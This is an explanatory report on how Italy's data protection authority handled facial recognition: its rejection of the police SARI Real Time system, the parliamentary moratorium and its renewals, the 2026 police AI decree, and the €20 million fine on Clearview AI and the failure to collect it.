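# The Italian data protection authority and facial recognition: SARI, Clearview AI, Trento and the moratorium

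## What law governs facial recognition in Italy, and what did the moratorium forbid?

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante) is Italy's independent data protection authority. It supervises how companies and public bodies handle personal data, and Parliament elects its four-member board. Between 2021 and 2024 it decided three cases on automated surveillance. It rejected SARI Real Time, a live facial recognition system meant for the police, fined the American company Clearview AI €20 million, and fined the Municipality of Trento €50,000 over AI surveillance research. In December 2021 Parliament passed a temporary suspension of facial recognition cameras in public places, usually called the moratorium.

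The Garante can act in three ways. It can give an opinion on a planned system, as it did with SARI Real Time, because an authority planning a high-risk use of personal data has to consult it first. A negative opinion carries no fine, but it leaves the system without clearance. The Garante can also order an organisation to stop using data. Finally, it can impose a fine, which under EU law can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Clearview AI* (2022) combined an order with a fine.

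### From a face to a template

Facial recognition software finds the face in an ordinary image, measures its features and turns them into a string of numbers called a biometric template. Two photographs of the same person give similar but rarely identical templates, so the software calculates how similar they are and reports a match when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold means the system misses fewer of the people it is looking for but flags more innocent people. In cases about attendance clocks at work, the Garante has treated both the first capture of a worker's face and each later check as biometric processing, even where the system extracts only a template.

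Real-time identification compares people with a database as they pass the camera, so that an officer can stop someone on the spot. Retrospective identification uses stored images, perhaps weeks after the event. To find one person on a watch-list (the set of faces the police are looking for), a real-time system has to make a template of everyone in view, including people the police are not looking for. *Initial wins in Italy just two months after the launch* (2021), an article by the Italian digital rights group Hermes Center for EDRi, a European network of such groups, reports that the Garante made this point about SARI Real Time. The Interior Ministry had promised to delete the images immediately, but the software would already have processed the faces by then.

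### Which rules bind a company, a city and the police

Italy has two sets of data protection rules, and which one applies depends on the purpose of the processing. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies and to public bodies outside criminal law enforcement. Legislative Decree 51/2018, the police data decree, implements the EU's Law Enforcement Directive and applies to authorities that prevent, investigate and prosecute crime.

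Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely unless a listed exception applies. One exception is explicit consent. An app that checks its owner's face can rely on this, but a supermarket with a camera over the door cannot get free and explicit consent from every customer who walks in. Public bodies usually rely on another exception, substantial public interest, which requires a law that is proportionate and contains safeguards.

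Under Article 7 of the police data decree, an authority may process biometric data only where this is strictly necessary, adequate safeguards exist, and EU law, a statute or a regulation authorised by statute specifically provides for it. Narrow alternatives cover vital interests and data that people have plainly made public themselves. The need for a specific provision was a problem for SARI Real Time, because a general duty to fight crime does not meet it.

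A company therefore falls under the GDPR, and the police fall under the police data decree when they pursue crime. Cities can fall under either. A municipality that films a square to manage traffic is under the GDPR, while its local police may come under the decree when they investigate offences.

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) adds a further layer for the police. Since 2 February 2025 its Article 5(1)(h) has prohibited real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, unless the use is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

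- a targeted search for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or of a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- the search for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

These exceptions apply only if a member state has passed a national law that allows them, and a court or an independent authority has to authorise each use, in advance except in urgent cases. In March 2026 Italy still had no such law, as Hermes Center (2026) pointed out in a statement for a coalition of rights groups, so not even the police should have been running live systems. The government approved a decree on police use of AI on 4 August 2026, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026).

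### The moratorium, clause by clause

The moratorium is in Article 9, paragraphs 9 to 12, of Decree-Law 139/2021, as converted by Law 205/2021. A decree-law is an emergency measure that the government issues with immediate effect and that lapses unless Parliament converts it into law within sixty days. This one dealt largely with pandemic rules for theatres, discos and stadiums. The Senate added the paragraphs on facial recognition during conversion.

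Parliament restricted facial recognition in Article 9, although the rest of the article mostly loosened the rules for public bodies. Until then, a public body had needed a statute or a regulation as its legal basis for processing personal data in the public interest, according to a dossier of the Camera dei Deputati, the lower house. Now a general administrative act could be enough, and in some cases the need to carry out a public task could be enough by itself.

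Paragraph 9 of *D.L. n. 139/2021* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2021) suspends the installation and use of video surveillance systems with facial recognition. It applies to public authorities and private parties, in public places and places open to the public. The latter include private premises that anyone can enter; Hermes Center gives the examples of a cinema and a supermarket. A shop owner who installs such a system breaches the suspension even if they never turn it on. The suspension lasts until legislation on the subject enters into force and, in the original text, no later than 31 December 2023.

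To define the devices covered, paragraph 9 uses the GDPR's definition of biometric data, meaning data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural traits and that allow or confirm unique identification. Plain footage does not meet that definition, so paragraph 10 exempts ordinary cameras that comply with the existing rules. As worded, the suspension would also not apply to a camera that recognised people by their walk, because paragraph 9 covers only systems that recognise faces. Hermes Center had wanted the suspension to cover every kind of biometric surveillance.

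Paragraph 9 does not distinguish between live and recorded images, so the moratorium covers both. Hermes Center has described it as covering only retrospective identification, because the AI Act already prohibits live identification. That is roughly right for the police, but Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act applies only to law enforcement. The GDPR and the moratorium are the obstacles for a department store that wants to scan its customers as they come in.

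Paragraph 11 sets the penalties by referring to two existing provisions, one for each set of rules. Article 42(1) of the police data decree sets fines of €50,000 to €150,000. Article 166(1) of Italy's privacy code leads to the lower tier of GDPR fines, with a ceiling of €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Camera dei Deputati dossier is misleading because it gives the €50,000 to €150,000 range for both, which is well below what a supermarket chain risked.

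Paragraph 12 exempts the authorities that prevent and prosecute crime or carry out criminal sentences from the suspension and its penalties, so long as the Garante has given a favourable opinion. The Garante gives this opinion under Article 24(1)(b) of the police data decree, which requires prior consultation for types of processing that carry a high risk, particularly where they use new technology. Courts and public prosecutors need no opinion when exercising their judicial functions.

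The scope of that last exemption is less clear. Hermes Center takes it to include investigations by the judicial police, the officers who work under a prosecutor's direction, although the text mentions only the judicial authority and the prosecutor. If Hermes Center is right, a lot of ordinary detective work on recorded footage does not have to go before the Garante.

### Where it came from, and whether it is still in force

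Most of the moratorium's wording comes from a bill that Filippo Sensi, a Democratic Party deputy, presented with five colleagues on 12 April 2021, the same week the Garante announced its rejection of SARI Real Time. In *Sospensione dell'installazione e dell'utilizzazione di impianti di videosorveglianza*, Sensi, Borghi and colleagues (2021) were mainly worried about town halls. Como's project seemed to be among the most advanced. Udine was adding 67 cameras to its existing 75, and its plans mentioned facial recognition as something for the future. The bill's sponsors objected that no common framework governed local authorities' use of biometric data, especially when local police investigate crimes. The potential scale was large, since Hermes Center counted 287 municipalities with Interior Ministry money for new video surveillance.

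The suspension Sensi proposed would have ended on 31 December 2021 and had no exception for the police. The Senate adopted his text almost word for word, extended the suspension by two years and added paragraph 12.

Parliament then extended the moratorium to 31 December 2025 when it converted a 2023 decree on public bodies into law. *DL Enti Pubblici*, a dossier by the Democratic Party's deputies, credits the extension to the party's initiative.

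The government's yearly decree postponing deadlines, Decree-Law 200/2025 of 31 December 2025, did not originally mention facial recognition. Parliament added the clause on it, Article 2(6-quater), when it converted the decree through Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 27 febbraio 2026, n. 26* (2026). The consolidated version, Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Decreto-legge 31 dicembre 2025, n. 200* (2025), puts Parliament's additions in double brackets, including this clause. The clause replaces "31 December 2025" with "31 December 2027" and took effect on 1 March 2026.

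The moratorium lapsed at the end of 2025, and Parliament revived it two months later. It now runs until 31 December 2027. Hermes Center credits the amendment to Riccardo Magi, a +Europa deputy, and describes it as having prevented the expiry, which omits the gap in January and February 2026. Because Italian law does not allow retroactive administrative fines, it would be of little use to argue that changing the date in paragraph 9 closes the gap after the fact. The gap probably mattered little in practice, because Article 9 of the GDPR and Article 7 of the police data decree applied throughout.

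The 2026 law changes the end date of the suspension in paragraph 9 but not that of the special penalties in paragraph 11, which was originally 31 December 2023. Read literally, the law therefore renews the suspension without the penalties. The Garante can still fine companies for unlawful biometric processing under the GDPR, which sets a higher maximum.

The moratorium could also end before 2027 if legislation on the subject enters into force. The June 2026 draft of the police AI decree, Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), contains no clause that amends or repeals the moratorium.

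### The moratorium in use: Lecce

In November 2022 the southern city of Lecce said it would start using facial recognition technology, and the Garante opened an inquiry. Euronews (2022) reported that the Garante told the city to describe the systems, their purpose and legal basis, and to list the databases the devices consulted. According to L'Indipendente's *Uso del riconoscimento facciale nelle città italiane* (2022), Lecce also had to submit an impact assessment, the written risk analysis that data protection law requires before high-risk processing begins.

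The Garante openly relied on the moratorium. Biometric Update's *Italy to limit face biometrics systems use nationwide to police* quotes its statement that the suspension arose from the need to regulate the conditions and guarantees for facial recognition in line with proportionality. The Garante also reminded cities that they need an "urban security pact" with central government before they use such video systems, and Lecce apparently had none. Biometric Update describes a loophole for municipalities that use facial recognition to fight crime, but paragraph 12 is stricter, because the authority concerned would still have needed the Garante's favourable opinion.

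The Garante opened inquiries in Lecce and in Arezzo, in Tuscany, at the same time, and news reports tend to pair them. Arezzo is a poor example of the moratorium, though, because the case did not involve facial recognition. According to the Garante's statement, reposted on a Nexa Center mailing list, the local police were due to test infrared glasses that read number plates and check the driver's documents against national databases. The Garante warned there about devices that let an employer monitor its workers remotely.

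In May 2024 the news agency Ansa reported that Rome was preparing facial recognition cameras for its metro stations ahead of the 2025 Jubilee, and the Garante asked for information. According to L'Indipendente's *Roma via al riconoscimento facciale per il Giubileo* (2024), the plan would conflict with the moratorium.

### Was the police exception too wide?

Hermes Center opposed any exemption for the police months before the Senate wrote one, partly because mistakes by the police can have worse consequences. A customer mistaken for a shoplifter by a supermarket's camera may be thrown out, while the same mistake by a police camera may lead to an arrest. Sensi and colleagues had stressed that these systems make more errors with women and ethnic minorities, citing measurements by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A moratorium that stops shops from using facial recognition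 but lets the police use it with a permit can therefore seem backwards.

In its 2026 statement, the coalition again called for a total ban on live and retrospective facial recognition, though it welcomed the renewal as a minimum level of protection. It also complained that it could not find out what the police use. It had filed several requests for access to information and met with claims of state secrecy.

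There is a serious case against a total ban, and Sensi's own bill contains some of the evidence for it. The bill records that American officers had used Clearview AI's app to investigate identity theft, card fraud, murder and the sexual exploitation of children. This is the officers' own account, and they admitted knowing little about how the company worked, so it is weak evidence of how often the technology helps. But if it helps in even a few child exploitation cases, a total ban is hard to defend. The EU's legislators evidently agreed, since they made exceptions in the AI Act for finding trafficking victims and missing people. Under paragraph 12, the Italian police still needed approval from the authority that had rejected SARI Real Time only months earlier.

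That is a decent answer for the police. But it doesn't cover prosecutors, who don't need the Garante's opinion, and the Garante can only refuse a system it knows about. The campaigners seem to be right on those two points.

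## Why did the Garante reject SARI Real Time, and may the police scan faces now?

SARI (Sistema Automatico di Riconoscimento Immagini, or automatic image recognition system) is the Interior Ministry's facial recognition system, and it has two versions. With SARI Enterprise, an officer uploads a single image, such as a still from a bank's security camera, and the software searches a database of people the police have photographed, including migrants they registered on arrival in Italy. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) explains that such programs return a list of candidates with a similarity percentage for each, so an officer still has to decide whether any of them is the right person.

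With SARI Real Time, the police put up cameras in a chosen area, and the software compares every face in view with a watch-list of up to 10,000 faces and alerts officers when it finds a match. *Riconoscimento facciale*, the announcement by the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali on 16 April 2021, describes a mobile system that the police could take wherever they needed it, either to keep public order or for a particular criminal investigation. It could also record the footage, and so serve as ordinary video surveillance. The police had not yet started using it when the Garante examined it.

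The Garante assessed the Enterprise version in July 2018 and had no objection. Officers were already searching the same database by typing in a description, such as hair colour or a tattoo, and the Garante regarded the automatic search as a new way of doing the same thing. This was a bit generous, because officers will probably search much more often with images. A search for brown hair and a scar may return too many records to be useful, while an image search can produce a short list in seconds. But Enterprise does at least start from one person whom the police have a reason to look for.

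### The opinion of 25 March 2021

The Garante's main concern about SARI Real Time was the number of people it would affect. The Garante pointed out that a system that processes everyone in view could include people at political and social demonstrations who are of no interest to the police. Being at a demonstration can reveal someone's political opinions, so a camera there could collect both biometric data and information about political opinions, both of which data protection law protects especially strictly.

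The Ministry's promise to delete the images immediately did not change the Garante's mind, because the processing would already have happened. Deletion would stop the police from working out a week later who was at a protest, but it would not help people who stay away because they know the cameras will check their faces. The Garante described a shift from targeted surveillance of some individuals to the possibility of universal surveillance.

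In the documents that the Ministry sent, the Garante also found no sign of the specific legal provision that the police data decree requires.

The Garante also said that an adequate law would have to take account of all the rights and freedoms involved and define the situations in which the police may use such a system, without leaving them wide discretion. The law would also have to address who can go on a watch-list, what happens after a false positive (a match with the wrong person), and whether the system works properly for people from ethnic minorities.

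The objection to mass surveillance is more naturally read to mean that scanning everyone is such a serious interference that only a precise and restrictive law could justify it. If scanning everyone were always unlawful, no law could authorise live facial recognition, because every live system has to process everyone in view, and there would be little point in this list of what the law should say. The Garante therefore seems to have rejected SARI Real Time as it stood in 2021 and left the decision about live facial recognition in general to Parliament.

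### An illustration of false alerts

An invented example shows why the Garante asked about false positives. If the police scan 50,000 people at a football match and the system wrongly matches 0.1% of them with someone on the watch-list, it will produce 50 wrong alerts.

If ten people on the watch-list are in the crowd and the system finds nine of them, the officers receive 59 alerts. About 85% of these are wrong, even though the system made a mistake about only one person in a thousand. Unless someone checks the alerts carefully first, most of the people the officers stop will be innocent.

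The 0.1% here is the error rate for each person scanned, not for each comparison. A system with a full watch-list compares each passer-by with 10,000 faces, so an error rate of 0.1% per comparison would produce an average of ten false matches per passer-by. To keep the rate at 0.1% per person, the software could make only about one mistake in every ten million comparisons.

Error rates may also differ between groups. If the rate is 0.5% for a minority of 5,000 among the 50,000 people, and 0.1% for everyone else, the system will produce 25 wrong alerts about the minority and 45 about the other 45,000 people. The minority, a tenth of the crowd, would then account for more than a third of the wrong alerts.

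### The cameras at the Stadio Olimpico

The next dispute was about the Stadio Olimpico in Rome, where a system took seven photographs of each spectator and kept them for seven days. The system stayed in use after inspections in August 2024 and January 2025, and in March 2025 a minister gave the Senate assurances about it. The Garante sent a demand on 28 May 2025, and the system was suspended the next day.

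The suspension was not a finding that the system was unlawful. The case shows a different use of facial recognition from SARI Real Time, in which a stadium can photograph everyone at the gate but search the photographs only if an incident occurs. Most of the people photographed are still innocent, but no officer stops anyone at the gate because of a wrong match. The government's draft rules for the police, issued a year later, covered both methods.

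### The draft decree and its critics

The police may now identify people in real time, within limits, under the 2026 police AI decree, which has been in force since 30 September 2026. Parliament had delegated the writing of these rules to the government in Law 132/2025, and the government sent its draft, Atto del Governo 418, to Parliament on 24 June 2026, according to the Camera dei Deputati print. Interior Minister Matteo Piantedosi had presented the plan at a press conference, which Domani covered in *«Nessun Grande fratello» Le regole del governo per l’Ia* ("No Big Brother"). The article's main concern was the security of the biometric data, which corrupt officers could abuse or criminals could obtain by getting into the databases.

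Articles 8 and 10 caused most of the argument. Article 8 covers real-time identification in public places. According to Il Post, the police may use it for two of the purposes the AI Act allows, which are preventing serious threats and finding missing people or victims. They may use it only to confirm the identity of someone they have already singled out or to locate someone they are looking for.

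A provincial police chief or another senior officer first sends a reasoned request to the public prosecutor, who decides how, when and for how long the police can use the system. In an urgent case, the police can start first, tell the prosecutor orally, and ask for authorisation within 24 hours. The prosecutor then has 24 hours to decide, so the system could run for two days before anyone outside the police approves its use. If the prosecutor refuses, the police have to stop and delete the data.

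Letting a prosecutor authorise scans is controversial because in Italy a prosecutor represents one side of the case. A prosecutor has to ask a judge for a wiretap, and live facial recognition similarly captures data about people as they go about their lives. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in an Estonian case, that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to authorise access to phone records. Italy then changed its own rules on phone records to require a judge. The Court's reasoning would seem to apply at least as strongly to scanning the faces of a whole crowd, though the government can reply that the AI Act calls for a "judicial authority" and that Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary.

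Article 10 covers retrospective identification, which the AI Act treats as high-risk but does not prohibit. The article lets the police add facial recognition software to existing video surveillance systems. They can switch the software on only after a crime, and only to identify people who are already under suspicion. These suspects can include people whose names the police do not know, such as a man filmed throwing a flare. The third paragraph, on places and events with particular public order needs, was the most sensitive part of the article.

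The Garante objected to the draft on 14 July 2026. The same month, *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a submission from a network of organisations, asked Parliament to demand that the government delete Article 10. It also criticised Article 8 and the oral procedure for urgent cases. It called for the government to report to Parliament every year on how the police use these systems and how they affect people's rights. It also discussed the impact assessments that the police should carry out.

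The network also wanted to exclude drug trafficking from the crimes that justify real-time identification. The AI Act includes it among the serious crimes for which a country may allow live searches for suspects, but it is much more common than terrorism. The network presumably feared that an exception for rare emergencies would become part of everyday police work.

The lawyer Micozzi (2026) concluded in *Relazione per l'audizione* that the draft did not fully follow the criteria in the delegation law, and he considered biometric identification its most problematic part. The government can legislate under delegated powers only within the limits that Parliament sets, and the Constitutional Court can strike down a provision that exceeds them. If a provision conflicts with a directly effective rule in the AI Act, an ordinary court can refuse to apply it or refer the question to the EU Court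 of Justice.

### What changed on 4 August

Sky TG24 reports that the government approved the decree with changes after a warning from the EU, and that a dispute over it had divided the governing parties. According to Vinciguerra (2026), in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*, two of them, Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia, had quarrelled over the decree for a week.

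The changes added safeguards but kept the basic structure. il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) lists checks by both a prosecutor and a judge, a ban on permanent biometric archives, and the deletion of images after seven days. Vinciguerra adds that the Garante got a stronger role and that the government narrowed the use of facial recognition after a crime.

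Francesco Paolo Sisto, the deputy justice minister, defended the decree by saying that it leaves nothing automatic to artificial intelligence. If officers really do check each match, this is a reasonable answer to the problem of false alerts, but it does not address the Garante's 2021 objection, because the software has to scan everyone in the crowd before officers have a match to check.

Sisto also said that the police can compare faces only with a database made for that specific purpose, which they must delete when the authorisation expires. They can build it from existing police archives or from images they have obtained lawfully, but not from pictures collected in bulk online. This would be a change from a standing watch-list of 10,000 faces, although a database made for one purpose could still contain a lot of people.

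### The rules in force

The final text is Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, published in issue 214 of the Gazzetta Ufficiale, Italy's official journal, on 15 September. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) describes a decree of 22 articles that also amends the criminal code and the code of criminal procedure. It confirms that the police can identify people in real time in the listed cases, with authorisation from the judicial authority, and that building biometric databases through mass, untargeted collection from the web is banned.

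The published rules on real-time identification seem broader than early reports suggested. Before publication, Il Post counted only two permitted purposes under Article 8. Studio Cataldi's *IA*, a summary of the published decree, says the police can also verify people's identity or locate them where there is sufficient evidence that they committed certain crimes listed in EU law. In some cases, they can also search for fugitives.

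The likely explanation is that the decree has two tracks. Article 8 deals with preventing threats and finding victims, while the rules on suspects belong to the code of criminal procedure. The network's submission to Parliament supports this, since it discusses how Article 8 relates to an Article 359-ter of that code. The two tracks might also explain the confusion about who authorises the scans. Sisto said that control would be divided between the prosecutor and the judge for preliminary investigations, but did not explain how. The prosecutor may authorise scans under one track and the judge under the other, or both may have to approve the same request. The phrase "judicial authority" does not show which is correct, since in Italian law it covers both prosecutors and judges.

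For places and events with particular security needs, the decree allows something close to the system at the Stadio Olimpico. Studio Cataldi explains that the police can link images of people's faces to the identity data from their tickets. They can use facial recognition only after someone has committed a crime, and the system automatically deletes the data after seven days. Italian football tickets carry the holder's name, so matching the flare-thrower's face to a photograph from the gate would give the police a name.

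This is less intrusive than SARI Real Time in one respect, because the software does not have to compare people's faces with a list as they come in. But the system still collects images of every spectator's face before there is a crime or a suspect. When a crime occurs, the software has to search the faces of people who had nothing to do with it. The seven-day limit reduces the risk that the images will become a permanent record of who attends which events, although a season-ticket holder's face will be collected again at the next home game.

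### Could the police now switch on SARI Real Time?

The decree removes the simplest reason for the 2021 rejection, which was that no law specifically authorised live facial recognition. It also partly defines when the police can use the technology.

It is less clear whether the decree deals with errors as the Garante wanted. The AI Act helps by forbidding the police to take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone solely because of a real-time match. The decree has general provisions on harm from AI. According to Studio Cataldi, an injured person can ask a court for access to technical documents about how the operator managed risks and supervised the system. NT+ Diritto adds that the court presumes the breach caused the damage, and that the injured person can sue in a court near home. These rules could help someone the police arrest because of a false match, if they apply to the police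 as they do to companies.

The new crime in Article 437-bis of the criminal code will probably help less. It carries one to five years in prison for failing to adopt the required security measures or human oversight for high-risk AI systems, but it applies only where the failure endangers someone's life or safety or the security of the state. Spending an hour in a police station because of a false match is unlikely to meet that condition.

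Studio Cataldi's summary does not mention a minimum standard of accuracy or a test of how well the systems work for ethnic minorities, but it is short and may have left them out. The training of officers matters too, because they have to reject the wrong matches. NT+ Diritto's *Dalle collaborazioni alla formazione*, a legal commentary from October 2026, argues that the less noticed provisions on research, testing and training determine the quality of everything else in the decree.

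So the police could not simply start using the 2021 version of SARI Real Time. They would need an authorisation for each use and, if Sisto's description is right, a separate database for each purpose. The AI Act also requires them to assess the effect on fundamental rights and, except in urgent cases, to register the system before they use it. They would still have to consult the Garante first. The Garante could object again, but it would have to show what is wrong with the particular system, because it could no longer say that the law doesn't address the subject.

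## Why was Clearview AI fined €20 million, and was the decision enforced?

Clearview AI, founded in 2017, has built its whole business on collecting faces in bulk from the web, a practice that the 2026 police AI decree bans. Its software gathers photographs from social networks, blogs, news sites and mugshot pages, and extracts faces from online videos. When the Garante decided the case on 10 February 2022, Clearview was advertising more than 10 billion facial images. It wanted 100 billion within a year, according to *€ 20 Mio Fine for Clearview AI in Italy* (2022), a statement by the Austrian privacy group noyb. It seems to have missed that target, since a later Czech article, Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, puts the figure at 60 billion.

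### From a scraped photograph to a search result

The software makes a biometric template of each face it collects. According to the full decision, published by Garante Privacy, the template consists of 512 "vectors" that follow the lines of the face, which probably means a list of 512 numbers. Clearview then converts the template into a hash, a code it uses to index the database.

When a police officer uploads a photograph, the software makes a template of that face too and compares it with the ones in the database. The officer gets back matching photographs, with links to the pages they came from. The results can also include other information that Clearview collected, such as the page title or the person's nationality or date of birth.

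Clearview says it doesn't store names, but an officer can often find a person's name by following the links in the search results. Suppose the police upload a picture of a man at a demonstration. The results might include his running club's website and a cousin's wedding album, even if he has never put a photograph of himself online. Clearview also keeps its copies of photographs after the original page has disappeared or become private, so he would remain in the database even if his cousin deleted the album.

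### How the case began

The Garante opened the case on its own initiative after press reports about Clearview, and four people complained during 2021. Clearview sent three of them reports containing 3, 13 and 9 photographs. The Garante later used these replies as part of its evidence that the company was processing the faces of people in Italy. An association also asked the Garante to find out whether the Italian state police used Clearview, but the decision contains no finding on this.

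The Garante sent Clearview questions on 9 March 2021 and started formal proceedings on 22 April. In May, noyb, the Hermes Center, the British charity Privacy International and the Greek group Homo Digitalis filed complaints in Italy, France, Austria, Greece and the United Kingdom. *Italian DPA fines Clearview AI for illegally monitoring and processing biometric data* (EDRi, 2022), the Hermes Center's account, presents the Center's complaint as the main reason for the fine. This slightly overstates the effect of the joint action, since the Garante's proceedings were already under way.

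### Did EU law reach Clearview?

Clearview's main defence was that the Garante had no authority over it. It had no office or customers in the EU, and it blocked Italian internet addresses from its platform. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, repeated the point after the fine, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's note *Clearview AI not in the clear* (2022).

Under Article 3(2), the GDPR applies to a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or if its processing is related to monitoring their behaviour there. The Garante found that Clearview met both conditions.

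To argue that Clearview offered services in the EU, the Garante relied on trial accounts that European public bodies had used until March 2020 and on a Swedish decision about police use of the software. It also cited Clearview's old privacy policy, which had mentioned the GDPR. Clearview removed those mentions in March 2021, after the Garante sent its first questions but before answering them. The timing looks bad, but the argument is fairly weak because Article 3(2)(a) concerns offers to the people whose data a company processes, and Clearview had offered its service to police forces. It had also closed the trial accounts a year before the Garante's first questions.

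Clearview's argument that it does not monitor people is better. It said that monitoring means watching someone over time, while its searches, much like Google's, show what is online at that moment. The Garante answered that Clearview turns images into biometric data and keeps adding new images, so a search can return an archive of one person over the years, including changes in their appearance. The comparison with Google is also weak because Clearview keeps photographs that are no longer online.

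The Garante also treated face matching as profiling, which the GDPR defines as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. This is more doubtful, because a match identifies someone without assessing what they are like. But the Garante probably didn't need this argument, because Article 3(2) covers processing "related to" monitoring, and the police may use the results to monitor someone even if Clearview does not.

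Clearview also argued that it only supplied a tool and that its customers were responsible for the searches. The Garante rejected this because Clearview chose the sources, designed the algorithm and ran the database before any customer uploaded a picture. That made it a controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process the data.

Clearview's lack of an EU office exposed it to more regulators. When a company has its main European office in one country, that country's authority normally leads the case for the whole EU. Without such an office, each national authority can act for its own territory, so Clearview faced several fines over the same database.

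### Why public photographs were not free to use

Clearview had not asked anyone for consent, so the only plausible legal basis was legitimate interest. That basis allows a company to process data without consent unless people's rights outweigh the interest it is pursuing. The Garante weighed Clearview's wish to make a profit against the rights of a huge number of people, including children, whose biometric data Clearview held with links that could reveal a lot about their private lives.

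This was a little unfair to Clearview, which had told the Garante that its service helped police identify violent criminals and paedophiles. The GDPR also lets an authority count the interests of third parties. The result would probably have been the same, though, since most people in a database of 10 billion images are not suspects. Even if Clearview had established a legitimate interest, Article 9 requires a separate exception for biometric data.

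One such exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. The Garante held that the company still needs an ordinary legal basis under Article 6 to use such photographs. Someone who posts a holiday picture for friends does not expect a foreign company to turn it into a template for the police, and the man in the cousin's wedding album had not published the picture himself.

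Besides Articles 6 and 9, the Garante found breaches of these provisions:

- Article 5, because Clearview was not open about what it did, used photographs for a purpose people could not expect, and set no limit on how long it kept them;
- Articles 12 to 15, because it did not inform people properly and handled their requests badly (some complainants had to write several times, and Clearview asked for an identity document as well as a photograph);
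- Article 27, because it had not appointed a representative in the EU.

The authority dropped a further charge about automated decisions because Clearview's customers, not Clearview, would make any decision about a person.

Along with the fine, the authority ordered Clearview to stop collecting and processing images of people in Italy, erase the data it already had on them, and name an EU representative, according to the European Data Protection Board's English summary, *Facial recognition* (2022).

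Even a willing company would find the erasure order difficult to carry out. Clearview says it does not know the names or addresses of the people in its pictures. It could delete every picture taken from Italian websites, but this would miss an Italian student pictured on an American university's page and remove many pictures of tourists. For the same reason, an outsider could not easily check whether Clearview had obeyed. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company has since argued in a British court that an order to delete data could end its business.

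### How the Garante arrived at €20 million

The GDPR caps fines at €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for companies that turn over more than €500 million a year. A company that turns over €2 billion could face a fine of up to €80 million, while one that turns over €50 million could still face up to €20 million, or 40% of its turnover.

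The Garante had no turnover figure for Clearview, so it used the fixed cap and fined the company the full amount. It assigned €3.8 million to each of Articles 5, 6 and 9, €2 million to each of Articles 12, 13, 14 and 15, and €600,000 to Article 27. These amounts add up to exactly €20 million, which suggests that the Garante chose the total first.

The Garante stressed that Clearview had continued after several other authorities intervened. The only mitigating factor it found was the company's clean record, but it evidently gave this no weight, since it still imposed the maximum fine. Clearview could have settled the case by obeying the orders and paying half the fine, €10 million, within 60 days.

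### Did Clearview pay?

By April 2025 Clearview had not paid the fine, and the data were still on its servers, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. Guido Scorza, the board member who had presented the case to the Garante, said he was working with the US Federal Trade Commission to officially notify the company of the decision.

It is unclear whether Clearview appealed in Italy. A foreign company has 60 days to appeal from the date it receives the decision, so if the official notification was still missing three years later, Clearview could argue that the period had not started. There is also no sign that anyone has verified a deletion. During the investigation, Clearview offered to remove the pictures of two complainants but insisted this was a gesture of goodwill.

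If an Italian company refuses to pay a fine, the state can seize its bank accounts and property. Clearview has no known assets in Italy, so the Garante would need help from an American court. Scorza hoped that a US judge would order Clearview to cooperate once it had been notified, though he regretted the lack of an international convention to rely on. His hope seems optimistic, because American states' laws on recognising foreign money judgments generally exclude fines. Clearview had also already told the Garante that proceedings like these would violate US public policy, which is a common ground for refusing recognition.

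noyb's lawyer Alan Dahi argued in 2022 that the decision closed the European market to Clearview and similar companies. That is partly true, but Clearview had closed its European trial accounts two years earlier, so the decision mainly made it harder to come back. Dahi's other example is not very encouraging either. PimEyes, a Polish company with a similar service, moved to the Seychelles after a complaint.

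### The other European cases

France's authority ordered Clearview to stop in late 2021, fined it €20 million in 2022 and added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied. Greece's authority also fined it €20 million in 2022. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and said it would look into whether the company's directors were personally liable. Clearview has ignored European fines of about €100 million in total, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*.

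In Britain, the Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview challenged the fine, and a first tribunal sided with it in October 2023 on the ground that the company worked only for foreign governments.

The Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling in October 2025, and its reasoning supports the Garante's view of monitoring. According to the summary of the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), monitoring can include automatically collecting and sorting data that someone else may later use for profiling, even if no human is watching. The title of Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* overstates the result, because the Upper Tribunal sent the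 case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine was justified.

Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. No judgment had been reported by early December. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the dispute using Privacy International's written argument, which supports the Commissioner. On that account, Clearview loses if the court finds that it itself monitors behaviour. Otherwise the judges must decide whether its processing is related to its customers' monitoring, and whether working for foreign states puts it outside the law's scope. They are interpreting the EU's GDPR as well as the British version, so Clearview could cite a favourable judgment to challenge the Italian decision, although it would not bind an Italian court.

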